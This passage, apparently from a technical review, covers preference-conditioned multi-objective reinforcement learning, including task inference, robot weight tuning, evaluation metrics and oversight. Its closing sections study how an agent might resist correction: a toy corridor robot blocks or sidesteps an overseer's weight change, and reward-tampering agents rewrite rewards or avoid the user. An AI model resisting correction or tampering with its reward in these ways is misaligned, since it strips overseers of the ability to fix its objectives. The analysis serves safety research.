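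*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) addresses this problem for zero-shot agents. The method adjusts the fitted task vector using an extra objective, a proxy for the mismatch in where the agent will go, while keeping the vector close to the original fit. It consistently outperformed existing ways of inferring the task and needed little extra computation. The best adjustment strength depends on how sparse the reward is, so an engineer must still choose it.

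Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization*, also fit the weights by regression, but they restrict the agent to outcomes that are likely enough in the stored data. Their model learns which discounted feature totals can follow from each state in that data. Given new weights, it picks the allowed outcome with the highest weighted total, and a second network supplies the action that leads there. If the data contained no trip to B, the robot would not head there, whatever B's fitted weight. It could still head there if the data included trips to B that nobody had labelled with rewards. The restriction also rules out good outcomes that the data don't cover, and the method assumes deterministic transitions.

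### Collecting the missing rewards

An agent can also gather the rewards it needs while it acts. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, add a bonus for uncertainty to each policy's predicted return, as Bagot and colleagues do. The agent scores each policy it could follow by

ψ·ŵ + β√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), where V = λI + Σφφᵀ

Here ψ contains the policy's successor features from the current state, ŵ is the regularized fit, and β sets the size of the bonus.

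After four pick-ups of A and none of B, with λ = β = 1, fetching only A scores 1.6 + 0.45 = 2.05. Fetching A and then B scores 1.6 + 0.86 = 2.46, so a robot that chooses once per trip collects B and receives −1. The fitted weights for A and B are then 1.67 and −0.5. On the next trip, A alone scores 2.07 and fetching both scores 1.96, so the robot skips B after collecting it once.

Rupf and colleagues prove that, if the successor features are perfect and the reward is linear in the features apart from noise, the total loss over n episodes grows roughly as d√n, where d is the number of features, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. On standard simulated control tasks, the agent needed only a handful of episodes to identify the reward, and it eventually matched or outperformed the usual regression, which used much more labelled data.

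However, this agent seeks out events that nobody has rewarded or penalized. That is reasonable if B carries a 1-point penalty, but not if B is contact with a person's foot. Subtracting the uncertainty term instead of adding it would make the agent avoid B, but then it would never discover whether B was valuable. An operator can avoid both problems by specifying the rewards for dangerous events in advance.

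If the reward changes, old data become misleading. Suppose the operator raises B's worth from −1 to 3 after the robot has picked it up 100 times. Even another 100 pick-ups bring the average only to 1. Rupf and colleagues include a variant that gives older data less weight. This corrects the average faster. It also raises the robot's uncertainty about B after a long time without it, so the robot eventually tries B again.

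### Demonstrations and trial runs

A demonstration gives less precise information than a reward, because it shows only that the expert preferred one outcome to the alternatives. If A is worth 1 and the expert fetches A and then stops, B must be worth 0 or less. If the expert fetches A and then B, B is worth between 0 and about 2.01. Both conclusions hold only if the expert acted optimally and could have done otherwise.

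Yang and colleagues infer the weights without demonstrations. The agent receives only a total reward, with no breakdown by objective, and keeps its preference-conditioned policy fixed. It draws weights from a bell-shaped distribution, runs the policy with them, and moves the distribution's centre towards weights that earned more reward.

Yang and colleagues tested this with hidden tasks that each rewarded a single objective, so the correct weight on that objective was always 1. On the fruit tree with six nutrients, 15 episodes were enough to put a weight of 0.96 on protein when only protein counted. For vitamins and minerals, the weight on the right nutrient reached 0.75. The results were much weaker in Super Mario Bros., even with 100 episodes per task. When only coins counted, the weight on coins was 0.70. But when only time counted, the largest weight went to staying alive, and when only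 defeating enemies counted, it went to coins. The paper describes the inferred weights as well aligned with the hidden ones, which is too generous for these two of the five Mario tasks.

Different weights can produce the same behaviour, in which case trial runs can't distinguish them. With A worth 1, the corridor robot fetches A and then B whether B is worth 0.3 or 1.5. But if the robot later starts in cell 1 instead of cell 0, it should fetch A first if B is worth 0.3 and B first if B is worth 1.5. Inferred weights can therefore work well in the situation where the agent inferred them and fail in others.

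### Tuning a robot by hand

The AMOR controller from Disney Research lets a person set the weights on a real robot. Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) trained one policy for a simulated humanoid and another for a two-legged robot with 20 joints. Each policy imitates recorded human movements, but it usually can't do so perfectly. When a recording is transferred to a differently shaped body, the feet may slide or sink into the ground, or the pose may be out of balance. The weights determine where the policy gives up accuracy.

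There are seven reward terms:

- the joint angles of the upper body, together with its height
- the joint angles of the lower body
- the ankle angles
- the positions, orientations and velocities of the hands and feet
- the orientation of the trunk
- the velocity of the body
- smoothness, which penalizes high torques and abrupt changes of action.

Every term also includes a constant bonus for not falling. Without it, a policy facing mostly penalties could get the highest return by falling over at once and ending the episode. Since the weights add up to 1, the operator can't remove this bonus by changing them.

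Each training episode used its own random weights, drawn uniformly from all non-negative weights that add up to 1. The weights stayed fixed during the episode, while the motion to imitate moved forward and sometimes jumped to a different recording. The researchers used PPO and combined the rewards at the advantage level. Training took about five days per character on one GPU, with 8,192 parallel simulations.

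With equal weights, the physical robot's joints jittered far more during a dance than the simulated robot's. The researchers raised the weight on smoothness, which reduced the jitter and brought the real movements closer to the simulated ones. Raising this weight also makes the robot follow the recording less closely.

A double pirouette required weights that changed during the motion. The robot needed a high weight on velocity at the start to build up enough spin, and more weight on smoothness towards the end to come out of the turn. The researchers found these settings in about one day by changing the weights on the real robot and observing the effects. Ten attempts would have taken about fifty days if they had retrained the policy for each setting. According to Alegre and colleagues, an earlier controller with fixed weights could not perform the motion. The pirouette is a demonstration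 without a measured success rate, and its weights may not suit another motion.

Adjustable weights also made training slower. Alegre and colleagues compared the adjustable policy with one trained by ordinary PPO for equal weights only. The fixed-weight policy converged faster and had a higher total reward at the end of training when both were evaluated at equal weights. They expect longer training to narrow this gap but have not shown this.

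### Policies that choose the weights

Changing seven weights by hand throughout every motion would be tedious, so Alegre and colleagues trained a high-level policy that observes the character and the upcoming motion and adjusts the weights up to 50 times a second. The original policy stays frozen. Like FB-CPR's agent, the high-level policy is rewarded when a discriminator classifies its movements as recordings. The original policy had collapsed into a few behaviours when it was trained directly with this reward.

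On the simulated humanoid, the average joint error over 80,000 episodes of 30 seconds was 9.55 degrees with the high-level policy and 10.02 degrees with equal weights, an improvement of about 5 percent. A better set of fixed weights might have achieved the same, so the result doesn't show that the weights have to vary over time.

An engineer can learn something about what the policy is doing from the chosen weights. For example, the weight on velocity rose briefly as the humanoid began to spin. But the high-level policy chose noticeably different weights for the same movements when the discriminator was given two frames at a time instead of thirty, so the weights depend on the details of the discriminator as well as on the motion.

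*Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison with well-chosen fixed weights. A four-legged robot carries a stack of loose boxes on a flat board across slopes and steps, with one weight for locomotion and another for keeping the boxes in place. The robot can't sense the boxes, so a second policy, the weight adjuster, chooses the weights based on the robot's own movements.

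On a steep slope, the adjuster put a weight of about 0.95 on the boxes while the robot stood still. It lowered the weight to between 0.5 and 0.7 on flat ground, then raised it to about 0.8 uphill and 0.9 downhill. Across 80 trials on the real robot, the system succeeded 85 percent of the time, compared with 67.5 percent for a policy trained with one fixed reward.

In simulation, the adjuster's average success rate was 69.9 percent. The best fixed weights for each terrain and number of boxes succeeded 73.8 percent of the time. The researchers chose those weights with hindsight, which gave the fixed weights an advantage, but the comparison provides no evidence that varying the weights within a trip was better than using good fixed ones. The adjuster's main advantage was that nobody had to search for the right weights for each condition.

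### The size of a weight and the size of a step

Before changing a weight, an operator needs to know what it multiplies. AMOR scales each reward term before applying the weights. The scaling factor for changes of action was 0.00001 on the humanoid and 1.5 on the robot, so a smoothness weight of 0.3 does not mean the same thing on both. Namura and colleagues instead divide each group of rewards by its typical variation during training. This makes the weights easier to compare, but their meaning depends on the training data, and the operator must keep a record of the scaling.

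When seven equal weights add up to 1, raising the smoothness weight from 1/7 to 0.4 reduces each of the other six to 0.1. Smoothness then counts four times as much as any other term, although its weight has not quite tripled. The trade-off depends on the ratios between weights, so raising a weight from 0.01 to 0.02 can matter more than raising it from 0.40 to 0.41.

Small steps let an operator stop before the behaviour gets worse. Namura and colleagues train their adjuster to change the weights gradually by letting it act only every 0.08 seconds and penalizing the squared change in the weights. Moving from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) in one step gives a squared change of 0.32, while four equal steps give a total of 0.08. They weaken the penalty when the robot's posture or commands change quickly, so the adjuster can still react.

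Behaviour can change abruptly even when the preference changes in small steps, as the corridor robot's switch at 2.01 shows. A gradual change also passes through every setting in between, some of which may be bad. When the weight on the boxes was below 0.4, the four-legged robot often dropped them early and did poorly on both objectives. Namura and colleagues consider such weights unsuitable for lasting use but think they may be useful briefly.

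### Changing the objective in mid-task

Of the methods that Abels and colleagues compared, only their preference-conditioned network adapted quickly to rare, abrupt changes of weights and also reached optimal policies when the weights changed regularly. De las Heras Molins and colleagues switched the objective halfway through a game of Tetris, from dropping pieces quickly and completing combinations to rotating pieces. The agent soon rotated pieces much more often, after a short delay because the network's memory of earlier steps still reflected play under the old weights. An operator should therefore allow some time before judging whether a change has worked.

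A policy trained with weights fixed within each episode acts as if the current weights will last. It can fail badly when the weights depend on the agent's position. Suppose only B counts while the corridor robot is in cells −1 and 0, and only A counts in cells 1 and 2. From cell 0 the robot steps right towards B, and from cell 1 it steps left towards A. It goes back and forth forever and collects nothing, although each step is optimal for the current weights.

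Li (2024), in *Multi-expert Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, studied this problem on a grid with two regions. Boxes counted in one region and water bottles in the other. To smooth the transition, the agent simulated its next few steps and based its weights on the regions it expected to pass through. The table gives averages per episode:

| Steps of look-ahead | Crossings between regions | Items that counted where they lay | Items that did not |
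|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 15 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

Looking ahead greatly reduced the back-and-forth movement. But when the agent looked more than five steps ahead, almost all the additional items it collected had no value in their region. Blending the weights had changed the objective, which is harmless if a bottle in the wrong region has zero value but not if its value is negative. The method also needs a simulator to predict the next steps.

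A switch can also leave the agent in a state that the new policy would never have reached. Suppose B is worth 3, and the corridor robot has just collected it in cell 2. The operator then changes B's worth to −1. The robot can't put B back, so the best plan is to walk to A. But a good policy for the new weights never collects B, so training may rarely have paired these weights with a state in which B was gone. The robot could therefore do anything in that state, including stand still.

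Whether training covers such cases depends on the algorithm. Yang and colleagues relabel stored steps with new weights, so their network also learns what to do under one preference in states it reached under another. PPO learns only from steps taken under the current weights, so AMOR's original policy and the four-legged robot's policy were not trained on switches, because their weights stayed fixed within each episode. The weight adjuster trained with changing weights, but the policy was frozen, so the adjuster could only learn to avoid switches that the policy handled badly, not improve how the policy handled them. A designer who expects mid-task changes can change the weights at random during training episodes, or start some episodes from states that the agent reached under different weights.

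## Testing whether behaviour follows the preference

An operator who changes a preference weight needs to know that the agent's behaviour will change to match. A good score on the usual benchmarks doesn't establish this, because the most common measure, hypervolume, is calculated from the outcomes without regard to which weights produced them.

### Range and obedience

Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that an agent's results equal or beat, measured from a reference point that the tester chooses. With two objectives, it is an area. Suppose a policy's average returns under three preferences are (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4), and the reference point is (0, 0). The region these returns cover has a height of 4 over the first unit of width, 3 over the next two units and 1 over the last, so the hypervolume is 4 + 6 + 1 = 11. Without (3, 3), it is 4 + 3 = 7.

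De las Heras Molins and colleagues note that the choice of reference point can have a large effect on hypervolume comparisons. With a reference point of (0, 0), the single outcome (3, 3) has a hypervolume of 9, while the pair (4, 1) and (1, 4) has 7. Moving the reference point to (−10, −10) reverses the ranking, giving the single outcome 169 and the pair 187.

Expected utility is the average weighted return over a range of preferences. For the weights (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), the best of the three outcomes is worth 4, 3 and 4 respectively, an average of 3.67. Now suppose the policy produces (1, 4) when the operator asks for the first objective and (4, 1) when asked for the second. The hypervolume is still 11. Expected utility is still 3.67 if the tester credits each preference with the best outcome in the set. If the tester scores the outcome the policy actually produced for each request,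 the values are 1, 3 and 1, and the average falls to 1.67.

Researchers use the name "expected utility" for both calculations. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani, 2026) uses it for the first, the best-in-set version, and calls the second "mean utility". Huang and colleagues use "expected utility" for the second. Only the second tests whether the agent's behaviour follows the preference it is given, while the first and hypervolume test the range of behaviour the agent can produce.

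The difference between the two averages, 2.00 here, is how much the policy loses by matching its behaviours to the wrong requests. A policy that always produces (3, 3) ignores the preference, yet it has no such gap, and its score of 3 is well above that of the policy with the swapped outcomes. The problem shows up in its hypervolume, which is only 9. A tester therefore needs both a measure of the set of outcomes, such as hypervolume, and a measure of how well each outcome fits the request that produced it.

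### The direction of each response

De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose measures based on rank correlation, which compares the order of the weights with the order of the results. In the example, raising the weight on the first objective from 0 to ½ to 1 should give returns of 1, 3 and 4 on that objective, so the correlation is +1. The swapped policy gives 4, 3 and 1, so its correlation is −1.

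With linear weights, theory supports this kind of test. Let ψ be the feature totals of an optimal policy for weights w, and ψ′ the totals of an optimal policy for w′. Each policy is at least as good as the other under its own weights:

w·ψ ≥ w·ψ′ and w′·ψ′ ≥ w′·ψ

Adding these and rearranging gives

(w′ − w)·(ψ′ − ψ) ≥ 0

If only the weight on B rises, the total of B therefore cannot fall. The same is true if the other weights all shrink by the same factor, because multiplying every weight by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. If the total falls by more than noise can explain, the policy is not optimal for at least one of the two settings. The tester must use the training discount factor, since the totals in the proof are discounted.

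The total of B doesn't have to rise every time its weight does. If A has a weight of 1 and B has weights of −1, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3, a perfect corridor robot's totals of B are 0, 0.729, 0.729, 0.729 and 0.9. Huang and colleagues measure rank accuracy as the share of pairs in which the higher weight gave a strictly higher result, so the perfect robot would score only 7 out of 10 because three pairs are tied. A fairer test is to count reversals, the pairs in which the higher weight gave a lower result.

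Their measure of response averages the slopes between neighbouring preference settings. If the settings are evenly spaced, the intermediate results cancel out and the average depends only on the first and last. A policy that responds steadily and one that jumps halfway through get the same score if their first and last results match, so the tester should also plot the results.

### A test procedure

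1. **Sweep the weights.** Vary one weight at a time, with the others in fixed proportion, and then try random combinations. In one of their two frameworks, Huang and colleagues used 15 settings for each style and 50 random preferences. Use the same starting states throughout, and record the total of every feature, along with events that no weight controls, such as falls. Huang and colleagues count the reward as zero for the remaining steps after a fall, so an early fall costs the policy whatever reward it would have earned later.
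2. **Check the directions.** Look for reversals in each feature as its own weight rises, and for large changes in the other features.
3. **Score every outcome under every weighting.** The outcome that the policy produced for a request should be the best of the whole collection under those weights. This needs no further training.
4. **Train specialists.** Train separate agents for a few single weightings, including extreme ones. They can reveal good behaviour that the shared policy never shows. A corridor robot that always fetches A and then B passes the previous check, but it earns 3.187 when B is worth 3, and a specialist earns 3.356.
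5. **Hold out regions of weights.** Train another copy of the agent without, for example, any worth of B between 1.5 and 2.5, and test it there. This region contains the switch at 2.01, so it is a harder test than a region where the best plan stays the same. Test weights beyond the training range separately.
6. **Change the weights during episodes.** Compare the return after the change with the best that an agent could still earn from the same state. If the corridor robot has just collected B and the operator makes B worth −1, walking to A earns 0.81 and standing still earns nothing. Specialists are a fair comparison only if they have also trained from such states.

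The table lists common failures, the signs of each and a way to confirm the cause.

| Failure | Sign | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The policy ignores the weights | Outcomes barely change during the sweep | Specialists for different weights behave differently and earn more |
| Outcomes go with the wrong requests | Reversals, and a large gap between the two versions of expected utility | Another request's outcome scores higher under the current weights |
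| Sudden jumps | Feature totals change abruptly between neighbouring weights | The two behaviours have unequal scores at the point of the jump |
| Poor behaviour at extreme weights | Falls, collisions or unfinished tasks near the ends of the sweep | A specialist does better; if it doesn't, the weighting itself is at fault |
| Neglected regions | Low scores relative to specialists, despite a small training error | Few training weights in that region, for example because of relabelling |
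| Errors in ψ | Measured feature totals differ from the predictions | The difference persists over many episodes of the same policy |

Some jumps in behaviour are correct. The corridor robot switches plans when B is worth about 2.01, the point at which both plans are worth about 2.465. If it didn't switch until B was worth 2.5, the tester would know that the switch came too late, because fetching B first would already be worth 2.906, compared with 2.823 for the other plan.

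Errors in ψ need checking one feature at a time because errors in different features can cancel. If the true totals are (1, 0.729) and the network predicts (1.1, 0.629), the predicted value is right when both items are worth 1, but 0.2 too low when B is worth 3. An agent that repeatedly earns less than the highest value it predicted at the start must have errors in ψ, because GPI with accurate predictions does at least as well as the best stored policy.

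### The heavy-duty truck

Pathare and colleagues trained a preference-conditioned policy for a simulated 44-tonne electric truck on a three-lane highway. Their safety objective also rewards arrival, with 4.41 euros for a completed trip and a penalty of 1,000 euros for a collision. The time objective is the driver's pay at 50 euros an hour, and the energy objective is the cost of electricity at 0.50 euros per kilowatt-hour. The truck has 200 steps, most of them one second long, to travel 3 km, which requires an average speed of about 15 metres per second. A separate filter blocks lane changes into gaps that are too small, regardless of the preference weights.

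The researchers tested 500 evenly spaced weightings for five episodes each, at three traffic densities. They left out policies that had collisions, because an early crash makes a trip look cheap, and kept those that offered the best trade-offs between driver and energy costs. These are four of the 19 that remained without traffic, with costs in euros:

| Policy | Trips completed | Average speed (m/s) | Driver cost | Energy cost | Total cost |
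|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest energy | 0% | 1.6 | 2.79 | 0.16 | 2.95 |
| Slowest to arrive | 100% | 19.0 | 2.20 | 1.63 | 3.83 |
| Cheapest to arrive | 100% | 21.2 | 1.98 | 1.76 | 3.74 |
| Fastest | 100% | 23.0 | 1.80 | 2.35 | 4.15 |

The lowest-energy policy crept forwards 341 metres before time ran out. Its total cost is the lowest in the table only because it omits the revenue from arriving. But the policy may be following its weights correctly. Driving at 21 metres per second would gain 4.41 in revenue and save 0.81 in driver cost, but add 1.60 in electricity cost. If safety and time have equal weights, creeping is better whenever the weight on energy exceeds about 0.62. Discounting probably widens that range, since a discount factor of 0.98 reduces revenue 140 steps away to about 6 percent of its value. More training would not fix this, so the operator has to avoid such weights or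 the designer has to make arrival a requirement.

The front without traffic also has a gap, with no policy averaging between 1.8 and 19 metres per second. If a truck is too slow to arrive, the driver's pay covers the full time at any speed, so slowing down further saves energy at no extra labour cost. With traffic, some outcomes fall within this range, but many of them are averages over trips that arrived and trips that did not. For example, one policy in medium traffic averaged 13.5 metres per second and completed three of five trips, so an operator who chose it as a compromise between time and energy would get a truck that often fails to arrive.

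Five episodes are also too few to show that a policy is safe. A policy that crashes on 45 percent of trips has about a 5 percent chance of completing five without a collision. Some policies probably reached the front by luck, so a tester should run the selected ones again on new episodes.

In place of a specialist, the researchers compared their results with a formula for a truck at constant speed. The formula gives a cheapest speed of 24.04 metres per second, at a total cost of 3.68 euros. The best learned policy came within 2 percent of that cost. At 23 metres per second, however, the formula gives an energy cost of about 1.87, while the fastest policy's was 2.35. Some of the excess may come from acceleration, which the formula leaves out.

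Did the truck follow its weights? Pathare and colleagues report that policies prioritizing energy tended to drive more slowly and those prioritizing driver cost faster, which is the right direction. But their tables of outcomes don't include the weights that produced them, so a reader can't check for reversals. The two kinds of utility provide better evidence. The researchers calculated both for 50 weightings, for their own method and for an earlier value-based one:

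| Method | Training steps | Best outcome in the set | Outcome for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 300,000 | −0.17 | −85.57 |
| Earlier method | 500,000 | −0.16 | −22.70 |
| New method | 300,000 | 0.36 | −1.70 |
| New method | 500,000 | 0.34 | −0.30 |

In the third column, neither method improves much between 300,000 and 500,000 steps. In the last column, both improve greatly, although results varied widely between runs. The earlier method's two final scores differ by more than 22. With a penalty of 1,000 per collision, a few crashes among the 50 requests could explain this gap. The best-in-set score would hide those crashes because it substitutes a safer policy's outcome. The new method also earned less on request than its set of behaviours allowed.

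### When the environment changes

All these tests can succeed in an environment that works like the one used in training and still say little about a different one. Nikulski and colleagues extend successor features to changed dynamics by describing the transition probabilities with weights as well. They assume that

P(s′ | s, a) = φ_P(s, a, s′)·p

where φ_P is a known vector of transition features and p describes the current conditions, such as how slippery the floor is. The agent learns a matrix τ for each policy, and its action values are pᵀτw. Given new values of p and w, it can adapt to changes in both the environment and the objective.

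The prediction is exact only for the first step, because τ still describes the later steps under the old dynamics. This adds a large term to the usual bound on GPI's loss:

2γφ_max‖w‖κ/(1 − γ)³

Here κ is an upper bound on how much the transition probabilities differ, and it is set by the stored policy whose training conditions differed most from the new ones. If the corridor robot now slips on 1 percent of its moves, κ is at least 0.02. With both items worth 1, the term is then at least 51, although the robot can't earn more than 1.729.

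Nikulski and colleagues' experiment is more encouraging. An agent crossed a 3 × 4 grid towards a good exit and away from a bad one, sometimes slipping sideways. It trained on four combinations of slipperiness and step cost, at the corners of the range, and the researchers tested it on 620 combinations across the range. It chose the best action in 93.6 percent of states, compared with 86.7 percent for ordinary universal successor features trained on the same four environments. The test supplied the true values of p and w, but the ordinary method could not use p, so the comparison mainly shows the value of knowing how the environment has changed.

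A version of ψ trained on varying slipperiness but a single step cost had the largest errors in its predicted values, yet it chose the best action 91.3 percent of the time, more often than two versions with smaller errors. An error affects behaviour only if it changes which action has the highest predicted value, so testers should measure both the size of the errors and how often ψ leads to the best action.

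### When the agent sees only part of the state

Often nobody tells the agent that conditions have changed, and its sensors may not show the whole state. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) tested FB agents in these situations and identified two failures. In state misidentification, the forward function F and the policy receive poor observations, so the agent misjudges where its actions lead. In task misidentification, the backward function B receives poor observations, so the agent computes the wrong task vector.

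Task misidentification can make the robot do the opposite of what was requested. In the empty corridor, the reward was −0.5 in cell 1 and 1 in cell 2, and these cells made up 25 and 10 percent of the stored data. Going right was worth 8.5. But if B represents the two cells identically, they share a single entry in the task vector, 0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.025. The robot then treats both cells as harmful and avoids them, even if F and the policy distinguish every position.

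Jeen and colleagues separated the two failures by giving noisy observations to only some of the networks, and an engineer with a simulator can do the same. For example, BFM-Zero's reward score fell by about a quarter when its developers limited the robot's sensing and randomized the physics at the same time. This kind of test could show how much of that loss came from the limited sensing.

The main experiment tested three simulated robots, either with noise added to their observations or with 20 percent of the observations blanked out. In five of the six cases, ordinary FB scored less than half as much as an FB agent that saw the full state. Adding a recurrent network that summarized the last 32 observations and actions improved the results, and the four-legged robot came close to the full-state score. Feeding in the last four observations and actions instead helped two robots but made the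 third perform worse than it did with no memory.

They also trained agents on robots with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping. At the usual values, in the middle of the training range, FB without memory matched the comparison agent on two of the three robots. At double the usual values, outside the range, it fell short on all three. The agent with memory did as well as or better than the others in every case. On two robots it slightly outperformed the comparison agent, which was supposed to be an upper limit on performance. This may be because the heavier robots explored less and so provided the comparison agent with poorer data.

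### Finding the behaviour behind a trade-off

Scores can show that a policy saves energy at some setting without revealing how it does so. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, describe a way for an inspector to look for the behaviour responsible:

1. Run the policy at one preference and cut the recordings into short segments.
2. Group similar segments into clusters.
3. Train a smaller policy to imitate all the recordings, and further copies that each leave out one cluster.
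4. Compare the copies' returns on each objective.

If leaving out a cluster raises one return and lowers another, that behaviour probably contributes to the trade-off. These are the results for a simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, with equal weights on speed and energy saving:

| Recordings used | Speed return | Energy-saving return |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
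| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

On video, cluster 0 showed short, slow hops, so it makes sense that the copy without them ran faster and used more energy. (The paper's discussion section has this result backwards.) Cluster 2 showed long, fast strides, and the copy without them ran slower and used less energy. But cluster 1 also showed fast strides, and the robot sped up without it, so a segment's appearance doesn't reliably predict its effect.

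The explanation also concerns the imitating policy, not the original. In the half-cheetah example, the imitator's speed return was 10 percent below the original's. For a simulated swimmer at one preference, it was 36 percent above, a larger difference than the effect of leaving out any cluster. An inspector could check for chance effects by leaving out random segments with the same total length as the cluster. When the half-cheetah's weights favoured speed, leaving out any one cluster made little difference, which may only mean that several clusters contained similar behaviour.

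The scores that Rajapakse and colleagues use to rank clusters are not comparable between robots either. Their formula multiplies each change by its preference weight. The published scores for the swimmer and a four-legged robot follow this formula, but those for the half-cheetah leave out the weights. When the weights are equal, this makes the half-cheetah's scores twice as large as the formula would give.

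The method needs a new training run for every cluster at every preference. For the half-cheetah, that meant 12 runs in addition to training the three full imitators. An inspector can begin with less work by watching a few typical segments at each setting. For the truck, average speed and distance travelled were enough to show that it hardly moved under the policy that used the least energy.

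## What an adjustable objective gives an overseer

Designers often discover that they specified the wrong reward only when they see what the trained agent does. If the error is in the objective weights given to an adjustable policy, an overseer can correct it in seconds, without retraining. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) include this advantage in their broader case for giving AI systems several explicit objectives, *Scalar reward is not enough*. They argue that we can't expect people to specify rewards correctly at the first attempt, and that priorities change during a system's lifetime.

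One proposal is a cycle in which the system learns policies for many trade-offs and runs one of them, and an overseer reviews the outcome after an incident or at a regular inspection. If the agent made a trade-off that people dislike, the overseer can select a different policy in seconds, without retraining. Other problems take longer to fix. If the agent's value estimates were wrong, it needs more training, and if an objective was missing, the designers have to change the system itself.

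Separate objectives also let an overseer see the trade-off in a decision. In the corridor, the feature totals show that a robot collects 0.344 more of A and 0.171 less of B if it fetches A first than if it fetches B first. An overseer who thinks B is worth three times as much as A can tell that this is a bad trade and which way to change the weights.

Vamplew and colleagues also want agents to notice trade-offs they have no guidance on. For example, a parrot might get loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If there is time, the system should ask a person or shut down safely. A preference-conditioned policy doesn't do this by itself, because it applies whatever weights it has, however unusual the situation.

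### Is a single number enough?

The 2021 paper by Vamplew and colleagues replies to *Reward is Enough*, in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximizing a scalar reward (a single number) is enough to produce intelligence. They held that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that methods for multiple objectives solve a specialised problem and usually don't generalise. Vamplew and colleagues answer that the scalar is the special case, since it is a reward vector with one entry. They add that an agent that has observed only a scalar reward has no basis for adapting when the objective changes.

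Silver and his co-authors are right about any fixed set of linear weights, because the agent then maximizes a single number. Even a preference-conditioned policy is a scalar-reward agent if we count w as part of its state. But you can't tell from the scalar how much each feature contributed. Without that information, an agent can't relabel old experience with new weights or learn successor features, and an overseer can't see the trade-offs. For oversight, this is a better argument for reward vectors than any claim that scalar agents would be less intelligent.

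Vamplew and colleagues also argue that maximizing a single reward is dangerous. *Reward is Enough* describes an agent that collects round pebbles and, to get more of them, learns to persuade people and build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity to make paperclips. Having several objectives reduces this danger only if they include the ones that matter. An agent with ten features, none of which concerns people's freedom, could be just as ruthless. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers or act in ways too complex for them to understand, but they think oversight is still worth attempting.

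### Several people, one system

When people use a system one after another, each can set their own weights. The overview *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that sets the weights for its user. The agent watches the user's reaction after each action. If the user seems displeased, it apologises, updates its model of the user's preferences and switches to a policy that fits them.

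The problem is harder when people share one outcome. The objectives must cover everything any of them considers relevant, and the choice of policy must reflect all their interests. Suppose one person in the corridor values each item at 1, and another values A at 1 and B at −1. Fetching both items is worth 1.729 to the first person and 0.271 to the second, while fetching A and stopping is worth 1 to each. Both plans average 1, so averaging the two people's weights doesn't determine which plan to choose.

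The overview describes two rules that give more protection to whoever does worst. The generalised Gini function sorts people's utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, fetching both items scores 0.7 × 0.271 + 0.3 × 1.729 ≈ 0.71, and stopping after A scores 1. Nash social welfare multiplies the n utilities together and takes the nth root, which gives 0.68 for fetching both and 1 for stopping after A. Its ranking doesn't change if someone reports all their utilities on a larger scale. Both rules favour stopping after A, but someone still has to choose the rule, and that choice is a judgement about fairness.

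A large number of objectives is a practical obstacle. Most research considers two to four, according to Vamplew and colleagues, and most existing algorithms are efficient only for small numbers. One influential theory lists ten human values, and a system with one objective per person could need far more objectives than that.

### Would the agent resist the change?

An overseer can correct an agent only if the agent lets the correction happen. Suppose the corridor robot starts with weights (1, 1), and the overseer plans to change them to (1, −1) as soon as the robot collects A. The robot can prevent this by first spending one step in cell 0 to block the signal.

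| Plan | Return if the robot treats its weights as permanent | Return if it foresees the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch A, then continue | 1.729 | 1.000 |
| Block the change, then fetch A and B | 1.556 | 1.556 |
| Fetch B, then A | 1.556 | 1.556 |

Both columns show each plan's value under the robot's present weights. A robot that treats those weights as permanent expects to fetch both items whether or not it blocks. Blocking would only delay its rewards by a step, reducing their value from 1.729 to 0.9 × 1.729 = 1.556, so it doesn't block. A robot that foresees the change predicts that if it doesn't block, it will collect A and then leave B alone. That is worth only 1, so it does better by blocking.

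The robot does equally well by fetching B first, before the overseer has a reason to intervene. Even if the overseer removed the blocking switch, the robot would still avoid the correction, using only ordinary moves. Designers therefore can't solve the problem just by forbidding interference with the equipment.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse this difference in general in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They first show that agents that maximize whatever reward they observe may have reason to rewrite the reward function. If the corridor robot could use one step to raise B's weight to 3, it would then observe a return of 0.9 × 3.356 = 3.02. An agent that scores future events by its present reward function has no such reason, because by the original weights the same plan is worth only 0.9 × 1.556 = 1.40, less than the 1.729 from leaving the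 weights alone. However, if such an agent foresees changes to its reward function, it may have reason to preserve the present one, whereas an agent that ignores future changes has no reason to influence them.

They illustrate this with an agent that moves rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, but the user corrects it if the agent walks past them. The agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain squares. An agent that maximizes observed reward uses the squares to make both objects rewarding, then collects both. An agent that foresees the correction avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores future changes neither avoids the user nor uses the squares, so the user corrects its reward function and it gathers diamonds as intended.

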